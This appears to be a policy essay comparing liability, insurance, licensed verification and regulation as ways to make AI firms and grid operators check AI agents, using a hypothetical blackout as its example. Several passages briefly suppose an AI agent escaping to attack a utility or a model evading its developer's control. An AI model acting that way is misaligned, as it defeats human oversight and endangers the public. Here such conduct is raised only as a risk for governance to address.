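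Trout supports his claim that developers neglect catastrophic risks with reports that leading firms rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, or ran them only after releasing a model. He also cites a survey in which about 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This is fairly good evidence that safety came second, but it doesn't show that competition was the reason, and researchers in any industry might want more research. Trout also thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run OpenAI and xAI, wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash against accidents, though he offers this only as an intuition.

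One reply is that liability applies to every competitor, so a careful vendor that delays its product falls less far behind if its rivals also expect to pay for blackouts. That works only if those rivals have enough money to pay damages. Otherwise, a start-up with few assets can undercut a richer company that spends more on safety.

### Causes that nobody can prove

Victims can't sue if they don't know what harmed them. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's model it was. After a blackout, victims know who runs the grid but may not know that AI was involved, so this protects the vendor and the model developer more than the operator.

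A chance of escaping liability can defeat deterrence when combined with another weakness, even if neither would do so alone. If victims of a blackout have a 40% chance of proving their case, the verification programme saves the operator $1.92 million a year, and the operator still buys it. If the operator can also pass half of any damages on to customers, the saving falls to $960,000 and the operator no longer buys it. Passing on half the damages would not have been enough by itself to change the decision.

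Delay can also weaken deterrence. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment. At an interest rate of 8%, a payment of $1.2 billion in ten years is worth about $556 million today, unless the court adds interest. But they also note that fear of long, expensive litigation can itself make companies more careful.

Ramakrishnan is more worried that liability discourages developers from looking for dangers, because what they find could help someone sue them. This happens in other industries too, but he considers it especially serious for AI because outsiders know so little about the newest models that society depends on developers to discover what could go wrong.

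Lawsuits can also bring out information, because victims in negligence cases have to investigate what a company knew and which precautions it skipped. Adam Raine's family, who sued OpenAI after the teenager's suicide, alleged that the company had compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. Ramakrishnan quotes a review of several studies as finding that harm to a company's reputation deters it more than the damages it has to pay. This effect is probably strongest for firms that sell to the public. A vendor with 50 utility customers would also worry about its reputation, but mainly among people who would already know about a blackout.

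### Attackers and suppliers out of reach

The threat of a lawsuit wouldn't deter a state from using an AI agent to attack a power grid. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, but no victim is known to have collected damages from them.

The threat of liability does little good if a firm has no practical way to stop an attack. Weil accepts that AI companies may be unable to keep out hackers working for a powerful state, and that they might need direct help from the government. Courts can still put pressure on firms that made an attack possible. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that American courts increasingly hold a firm responsible for foreseeable misuse of its product by others, but expect US states to differ. A developer that released a capable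 hacking model without safeguards might therefore be liable, and so might an operator that left its controls exposed.

Liability may also fail to deter foreign developers. They can be liable for harm in another country, but victims will struggle to collect from a developer with no assets there. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's court judgments, but doubts that the United States and China would agree to one. Without such a treaty, victims can still sue the local vendor that chose the foreign model. This gives the vendor a reason to examine the model carefully, but the vendor may not be able to find every flaw or persuade the developer to fix the ones it finds.

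### Research that helps competitors

Liability also gives firms too little reason to pay for safety research, because others can use the results. Suppose a research project would cost $20 million and cut the expected damages of ten vendors by $5 million each. The industry would save $50 million, but no vendor would pay for the project alone. Even a vendor with 30% of the market might save only $15 million, less than the project's cost.

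Weil calls safety research a public good problem. Any number of firms can use a new safety method at once, and it is hard to stop them from learning it. Vendors could share the cost, but each would prefer to let the others pay. Trout adds that much safety research is expensive at the start, whatever the firm's size, so a company with few customers gets little back. He expects the shortage of research to be worst for exploratory work that might lead to new ways of building AI systems, and less serious for small improvements to existing products.

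An operator is less affected, since much of its verification has to be specific to its own grid anyway.

### How much should AI policy rely on liability?

People who agree on most of these weaknesses draw different conclusions from them. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability should come first, because it makes AI companies pay for the risks they impose on strangers, and that other policies should fill the gaps. Weil also thinks regulators know too little to write good rules, since even developers don't know how to make very capable systems safe. A firm that expects to pay for the harm has a reason to keep searching for better precautions.

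Weil would address the judgment-proof problem by making firms pay extra after a near miss, when a small accident suggests that a catastrophe could easily have happened. He admits that this fails if there are no near misses, or if the precautions that prevent small accidents do little to prevent large ones. Both are plausible in the running example. A faulty update that reached all 50 grids at once would give no warning, and a vendor could prevent most single mistakes without making the update process safer.

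If they had to choose between regulation and liability, Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation. They see liability as a stopgap until good rules exist and a useful addition afterwards. Courts can judge a new technology case by case, and companies may find many separate courts harder to influence than one agency. Liability can also encourage firms to do more than the rules require. But liability alone gives a company too little incentive to prevent a loss larger than it can pay, and they see adding rules that apply before the accident as an obvious way to supply the rest.

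Ramakrishnan, one of the three, has shifted his emphasis more than once. In September 2024 he wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, because detailed rules might be premature before highly dangerous capabilities appeared. He now writes that such capabilities are emerging and that the government or independent experts urgently need the power to check developers' work.

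Ramakrishnan and Weil also disagree about negligence law. Weil argues that it can't hold a developer liable when its model fails in a way that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that a court could find it careless to release such a model at all. He found no case in which a developer had defended itself by claiming that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. That supports him only weakly, because there have been few cases about dangerous model behavior and courts have decided even fewer.

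Weil's case against relying on regulators is weaker for operators than for model developers. A grid regulator can require a safety margin or a device that blocks dangerous commands without understanding how an AI model reasons. It can also inspect a public utility that a lawsuit would barely affect. Nobody yet knows which rules would be enough for the developer of the underlying model, so the argument for leaving some of the risk with that company is stronger.

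## Which laws would make liability work better?

For a grid operator, direct rules would probably do more than any reform of liability. A regulator can order the operator to test its AI agent and limit what the agent can do, and can fine the operator for refusing, regardless of what a court would award blackout victims. For vendors and model developers, compulsory insurance looks more promising, because it gives an insurer with enough money to pay claims a reason to check their work. But insurance helps only if vendors and developers are liable, and two recent state bills would have reduced their liability.

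The table compares the main proposals.

| Design | Effect on the motive to verify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared liability, as for nuclear plants | Operators pay for each other's accidents, so they check each other | Fails if one defect strikes everyone |
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer loses money if the firm is careless | Does little where liability is weak |
| Licensed verifiers | The firm must satisfy an outside expert | The firm picks and pays the expert |
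| Liability shields | The firm does what earns the shield | The firm has no reason to do more |
| Damages for near misses | The firm pays before a catastrophe happens | The firm may hide near misses |
| Government backstop | Weaker, unless the government sets conditions | Taxpayers carry the risk |
| Direct rules | The firm must verify whatever it would owe | The rules may be wrong or out of date |

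### How nuclear operators pay for each other's accidents

In the 1950s, American companies hesitated to build nuclear plants because one accident could bankrupt them and insurers would not cover the whole risk. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now runs until 2065. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the sums as of July 2025. The scheme works like this:

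1. The plant's operator pays. Its insurance also covers the reactor's designer and other suppliers, so victims don't have to work out which firm was at fault. After the most serious accidents, the operator can't defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care.
2. The operator must buy $500 million of liability insurance for each site. The average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year.
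3. If the damage exceeds $500 million, all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million each. That provides another $15 billion.
4. If even this may not be enough, each reactor can owe up to 5% more, or about $750 million in total.
5. The industry's liability stops there, at a little over $16 billion.
6. Congress has committed itself to consider further help for victims, but has not promised any amount.

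No accident has come close to the cap. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, out of $140 million then available. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They also settled a class action over residents' economic losses. The shops in the running example would have little chance of being compensated for such losses.

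The shared payments do little to punish the operator that caused the accident. If an accident cost $10 billion, insurers would pay $500 million and owners would owe $100 million for each reactor, whether or not it was the one that failed. The careless operator would also lose its plant, which is probably a stronger deterrent. But the owners of the other 94 reactors would pay almost 99% of the shared bill, so they have good reason to worry about a badly run plant.

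The same idea could work for power grids. Suppose the law made 50 grid operators pay for everything that victims lost, including sales, and each had to buy $100 million of insurance and share any loss above that. After the $1.2 billion blackout, each would owe $22 million. If only one operator bought the $1 million verification programme, it would save about $88,000 a year in shared payments and $400,000 in premiums, which is less than the programme costs. If all 50 bought it, each would save $4.8 million a year, so they would have a strong reason to require it of one another.

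### Did this make nuclear plants safer?

Nuclear utilities started checking each other only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practice. They also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and requires members to join INPO.

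*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that INPO once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by passing warnings the two had ignored to the company's board and the federal regulator. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells liability cover, sends specialized engineers to inspect plants and make recommendations to the operators.

American plants became more reliable. Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from roughly seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. But the federal regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every utility knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. Trout relies mostly on case studies by other researchers, who found INPO very effective but could not separate its effect from the effects of regulation and public opinion. Insurers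 and peers probably helped, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

Trout thinks it is important that American Nuclear Insurers is the only pool selling this liability cover. It can pay for inspections and research without worrying that a rival will use the results or lure away its customers. Cyber insurers had no such protection. But a monopoly can overcharge, so Trout suggests regulating premiums or encouraging the industry to form a mutual.

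### Would the same scheme suit AI?

Trout wants to copy much of it for the developers of the most capable AI models. Only they would be liable to victims of what he calls "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have, and their liability would be strict. The law would cap that liability and make them insure against it.

A liability cap need not make developers less careful. A firm can't pay more than it has, so a cap set well above that amount, combined with compulsory insurance, would put more money at stake than before. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would mainly lead them to scale back their activity. He also thinks insurance should be compulsory because the developers who pull ahead may be the ones who most underestimate the danger.

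*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also treats nuclear power as the closest parallel to advanced AI. Some critics object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, and it replies that it is comparing AI with civilian power plants. It concedes that the sources and likelihood of a catastrophe are less clear with AI than with nuclear power.

A reactor also stays where it is, needs a license and changes slowly, so an inspector can visit it and expect the findings to hold for a while. But a vendor can put a new version of its agent on 50 grids overnight. It's fairly clear when a reactor has had an accident, whereas *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes about which events count as an "AI incident" that insurance should cover. If an agent's wrong command blacked out a grid that was already running without its safety margin, the insurer could call it an ordinary grid failure.

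The shared payments would also be harder to arrange. Three developers account for most deployments, so to match the nuclear industry's $15 billion, each would have to promise about $5 billion. The largest could probably afford it, but they might have the same kind of accident at the same time. Reactor operators can cover each other's losses because reactors rarely fail together. If one faulty update blacked out all 50 grids in the earlier example, each operator's share of the $60 billion loss would be $1.2 billion, the same amount it would have owed without the pool.

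In Europe, governments start paying much sooner. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, the Paris Convention on nuclear liability calls for at least €700 million of private cover, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from member countries together. An AI version would rely less on other firms staying solvent, but it would put taxpayers' money at risk earlier.

The biggest problem for infrastructure is that Trout would concentrate liability on the model developer. The nuclear scheme concentrates it on the plant's operator, not the firm that designed the reactor. Trout argues that an operator can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous and harder to understand. That argument makes sense for an agent that escapes and attacks a water utility. In the running example, however, the most cost-effective precaution is probably a protective device on the grid,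 which the developer can't install. For AI that has permission to control equipment, it would be better to copy the nuclear rule and make the operator pay.

### Insurers or licensed verifiers?

Many people who doubt that governments can write good safety rules for AI want private experts to do the checking. Gillian Hadfield calls her version "regulatory markets". The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license independent verification organizations, which would compete to check AI developers. Dean Ball has argued for a similar system, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned his ideas into model legislation. They argue that private verifiers would know the technology better than an agency and could update their tests more quickly.

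In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) agrees that private experts should do the work but wants insurers to be in charge. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and insurers would examine them before covering them. An insurer could hire the same specialists that a licensed verifier would.

| | Licensed verifier | Compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the check? | The developer, through fees | The developer, through premiums |
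| Who loses if the check is wrong? | Mainly the victims, though the verifier may lose its license | The insurer, up to the policy's limit |
| What must the government judge? | Whether the verifiers' methods are good enough | How much cover to require, and whether insurers can pay |

Weil objects to licensed verifiers mainly because a developer would choose the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, firms that issued securities could shop around for favorable credit ratings, and the rating agencies had reason to give them. Supporters of verifiers reply that the government could revoke a lenient verifier's license. Weil answers that officials would then need the expertise they supposedly lack.

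Supporters also cite Underwriters Laboratories, which people still trust even though manufacturers now pay it to test their own products. Weil thinks this arrangement works because the people a toaster might burn are usually the ones who bought it, so they insist on a good test. But advanced AI mostly endangers people who didn't buy it. Underwriters Laboratories also built its reputation while it answered to fire insurers, who had to pay claims if it was wrong.

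One objection to Weil is that firms can shop for lenient insurers too, as they did with cyber insurance, and a law requiring AI insurance would not by itself stop them. A careless insurer eventually loses money, but when disasters are very rare, that could take decades. Weil accepts that having money at stake is not enough. He would require customers to bear part of each loss and insurers to hold enough capital to pay claims.

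He also concedes that for the most extreme disasters, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, because it would go bankrupt long before it covered all the losses. He would therefore require insurers to publish their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight.

Weil argues that insurers can price such a new risk, since they covered satellites before any had been lost and reactors before any had melted down. An insurer that knew little could charge more, which would encourage developers to let outsiders examine their models. He proposes one-year policies that cover the whole company, with a new assessment after a major change, such as a move to release a model's weights. This should keep the work of assessment manageable, though it may be too slow for a vendor whose agent changes every week.

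Weil's proposal is for model developers, but its effect is easier to see with the vendor in the running example. Suppose the vendor would certainly owe the $200 million that victims could recover, but has only $20 million and no insurance. The protective device costs $200,000 a year and would save the vendor only $60,000, so the vendor skips it. If the law required $200 million of cover and the premium matched the risk, the device would cut the premium from $1 million a year to $400,000, so the vendor would buy it. The vendor would still skip the other $800,000 of tests and audits, which would take only another $200,000 off the premium.

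Compulsory insurance would have much less effect on the New York operator, because the full verification programme could save its insurer only $72,000 a year. Lawmakers who want insurers to police grid operators would therefore have to increase the operators' liability first.

### What Congress and the states have done

Licensed verifiers have more political support so far. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require them. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as still in House committees. Fathom (2026) welcomed it as the most complete federal plan yet for outside verification. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry resisted an earlier draft and that one critic called its auditing "aggressive".

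The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply its verification rules to developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. Each would have to retain a licensed verifier and give it access to records, staff and systems. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. Developers that broke the rules could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation.

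The bill deals with some of Weil's worries. Verifiers would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and the government could order extra assessments. It would generally have to revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

But verifiers would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Only people who suffered serious physical injury, or the families of those killed, could sue, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct, not just carelessness. Few firms might accept the job without some protection, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them. Still, with immunity this broad, verifiers' main reason to be thorough would be the threat of losing their license.

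The bill would do little about the running example. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also come from certain kinds of event, such as a model helping to make weapons, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. An authorized agent that opens the wrong switch by mistake doesn't fit any of these. The definition would probably cover an agent that broke into a utility from outside and blacked out a region.

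State efforts have had mixed results. California's SB 813 would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state, but it failed this session. Weil reports that Connecticut has gone furthest. Its spring 2026 law sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department can approve up to five verifiers. Their certification will help a company in court but won't protect it completely. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

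### What a legal shield does to the motive to verify

A liability shield protects firms from lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. Weil objects that shielded firms have reason to do only what those conditions require, whereas liability would encourage them to reduce risk in any worthwhile way.

An operator that would have to pay the full $1.2 billion after a blackout would buy the whole $1 million verification programme. If the law instead protected from liability any operator that installed the protective device, the operator would spend $200,000 on the device and skip the other $800,000 of precautions, although these would save society $1.2 million a year.

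A shield can have the opposite effect where liability is weak. Suppose an operator would pay only $50 million after a blackout. Without a shield, the device would save it $150,000 a year in expected payments, which is less than the device costs. With a shield, the device would remove the entire expected payment of $250,000 a year, so the operator would buy it. A shield might therefore lead some operators that face little liability today to take more care, as long as it required a precaution that works.

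The conditions in Illinois's SB 3444, filed in February 2026, were much easier to meet. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer would not be liable for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for at least $1 billion of property damage, if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. It could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

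Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that OpenAI supported the bill, while Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Munis notes that the bill had no way to enforce the safety plans. Lior told her that fault usually doesn't matter when an activity is highly dangerous, and that proving intent would be very hard.

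According to *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), OpenAI told the state senate in May that it did "not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". The bill was still in committee on May 22 (BillTrack50, 2026) and doesn't appear to have passed since.

The thresholds would have weakened deterrence where the harm was greatest. The blackout in the running example causes one death and at most $200 million of physical damage, so the model developer could still be sued. If the same fault hit 50 grids and caused $10 billion of damage, a developer that had been careless but not reckless could owe nothing. Developers would therefore have reason to ignore the worst case when deciding how much to spend on preventing shared defects.

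The SAFETY Act of 2002 offers companies protection from liability on stricter terms. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, companies worried that victims would sue them if their security products failed to stop a terrorist. Under the act, a company can submit a product to the Department of Homeland Security, which examines how well it works and how much insurance the company can reasonably buy. If the department approves the product, the company's liability after a terrorist attack is limited to the amount of that insurance. A second, stricter review can give the company a defense that usually defeats claims altogether, unless the company misled the department.

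The review gives a company a reason to collect evidence, and it has covered some cybersecurity products. But the act helps only after the government has declared an attack to be terrorism, and the government does not seem to have made any such declaration under the act public, so the act's effect on safety is largely untested. CSIS suggests a similar federal scheme for AI. For a grid agent, officials would have to decide whether an approval still held after the vendor changed the model, and a long approval could protect a product that nobody had recently tested.

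### Charging for near misses

Weil wants courts to charge firms for near misses through punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. In the earlier example, a $2 billion vendor served 50 grids and faced only $2 million of the $60 million annual expected loss. If near misses happened once in 20 years, such as a faulty update that blacked out one town before the vendor withdrew it, a court could add the missing $58 million a year by charging the vendor $1.16 billion for each one. But if they happened only once in 100 years, the court would have to charge $5.8 billion, which the vendor couldn't pay.

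American courts would probably resist such an award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. If the town lost $5 million, that would suggest a limit of less than $50 million. The court has sometimes considered the harm that could have happened, so it might allow more, but $1.16 billion would be hard to defend. Lawyers would also dispute how close the town's blackout had come to a catastrophe.

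A large charge for near misses also gives firms a strong reason to hide them. The vendor could describe the faulty update as routine maintenance, and perhaps nobody outside the company would find out. Near-miss damages therefore depend on reliable incident reports.

### Who pays for the largest losses?

Some losses would be too large for any combination of firms and insurers to pay. Weil notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion and that an AI catastrophe could cost as much. A government backstop, a promise to pay losses above what private insurers cover, could at least compensate more of the victims.

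The usual model is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. After September 11, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which held up construction projects and grounded aircraft. The act requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover, and the government pays most of an insurer's losses above a deductible. Total payouts can't exceed $100 billion a year.

A government backstop can keep insurance available, but it gives nobody a reason to verify anything. It may even weaken insurers' motive to do so, since they can ignore losses the government promises to pay. The terrorism program charges insurers nothing in advance, although the government can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on policies.

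A government backstop for AI losses could work better if it came with conditions. Suppose private insurers covered the first $20 billion of the 50-grid disaster and the government covered the other $40 billion. At a 1 in 1,000 annual chance, a fair fee for the government's share would be $40 million a year. If the government waived that fee for a vendor that took the $10 million precaution, the vendor would take it, because the precaution costs less than the fee. But officials would have to estimate the risk and check the precaution, which requires the kind of expertise that supporters of private verification think governments lack.

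Insurers can afford a $1.2 billion loss, so the blackout in the running example doesn't need a government backstop. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop in stages for AI losses that strike many firms at once. Trout and colleagues list other options for such losses, including a mutual insurer owned by the model developers and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. The mutual would have the best reason to inspect its members, but with so few of them it might struggle to survive one very large claim.

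### Rules that don't depend on a lawsuit

Regulators can order a firm to verify without changing what it owes to victims. In North America, grid operators have had to follow mandatory reliability standards since 2007, under a law that Congress passed after the 2003 blackout. The maximum fine is more than $1 million per violation per day, though most fines are far lower. In 2019 one utility was fined $10 million for 127 violations of cybersecurity standards, although nobody had lost power. Regulators can therefore apply pressure much earlier than victims, who usually can't sue until something has gone wrong.

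One of the standards requires utilities to keep trees away from major power lines. Outages caused by trees growing into those lines have become rare since 2003, which suggests that a simple rule backed by inspections can work. Utilities also had the blackout itself as a warning, so the rule is probably not the only reason for the decline.

No standard seems to deal specifically with AI agents. People who run a major control room must pass an exam and hold a certificate, but an agent that issues the same commands needs neither. Another standard requires utilities to test changes to their most important computer systems, but the test mainly has to show that security controls still work, so an agent could pass it and still make poor decisions about the grid.

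The tests and audits beyond the protective device would cost the New York operator $800,000 a year and save it only $85,000. A rule requiring them would have to add at least $715,000 to the cost of skipping them. A $3 million fine with a one in four chance of detection would be enough, since the expected penalty is $750,000, and the fine doesn't depend on what victims could win in court.

Direct rules are the best substitute for liability where the law blocks most claims. They can also apply to public operators that victims can't sue, such as the irrigation district that paid a $12 million settlement after the 2011 blackout. But a fine doesn't compensate victims, and a publicly owned operator may pass it on to its customers.

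The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the vendor as well. It treats AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. The vendor of such a system must manage its risks, document it, build in logging, and design it so that people can oversee it. For these systems, the vendor generally checks its own compliance, without an outside verifier.

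The switching agent may not count as a safety component. The act's introduction describes safety components in infrastructure as systems that protect it but aren't needed for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. An agent that runs the switches doesn't fit that description well. But the act's definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property, and the agent fits that much better.

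These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027. The delay also affects lawsuits, because under the EU's new product liability rules a breach of such duties can lead a court to presume that the product was defective. For about a year, the patient's family will have the new right to sue but won't be able to rely on a breach of these duties.

In the United States, breaking a safety rule can be good evidence of carelessness, and in many states it can establish negligence by itself. But a weak rule can hurt victims, because an operator that follows it can cite its compliance as evidence of reasonable care, as Texas wires companies can when they follow official guidelines. A rule that required only a human signature on each command might make operators harder to sue without making the grid safer.

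### Reporting what went wrong

Incident reports help regulators, insurers and victims. American utilities already have to tell the Department of Energy about large power cuts, but those reports focus on conventional failures. Once the EU's duties for high-risk AI apply, vendors will have to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it. The FRONTIER Act would require model developers to report critical safety incidents, including a loss of control over a model. If an incident threatened imminent death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. These requirements wouldn't cover a utility whose AI agent merely made a bad decision.

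CSIS and Trout et al. propose an American database of AI incidents, modeled partly on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to NASA can usually avoid a penalty, so investigators hear about dangers before a crash. CSIS considers the database its cheapest proposal and the one the others depend on, because it would supply the loss records that insurers lack.

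But a confidential report doesn't help the factory's lawyers, and the threat of damages for near misses would discourage firms from filing one. Trout and colleagues would make disclosure compulsory for severe incidents and keep an anonymous, voluntary system for others. The operator could then report a wrong command that the protective device had blocked without giving future claimants evidence. After a blackout, it would have to disclose what happened, and the law could require it to preserve the agent's logs.
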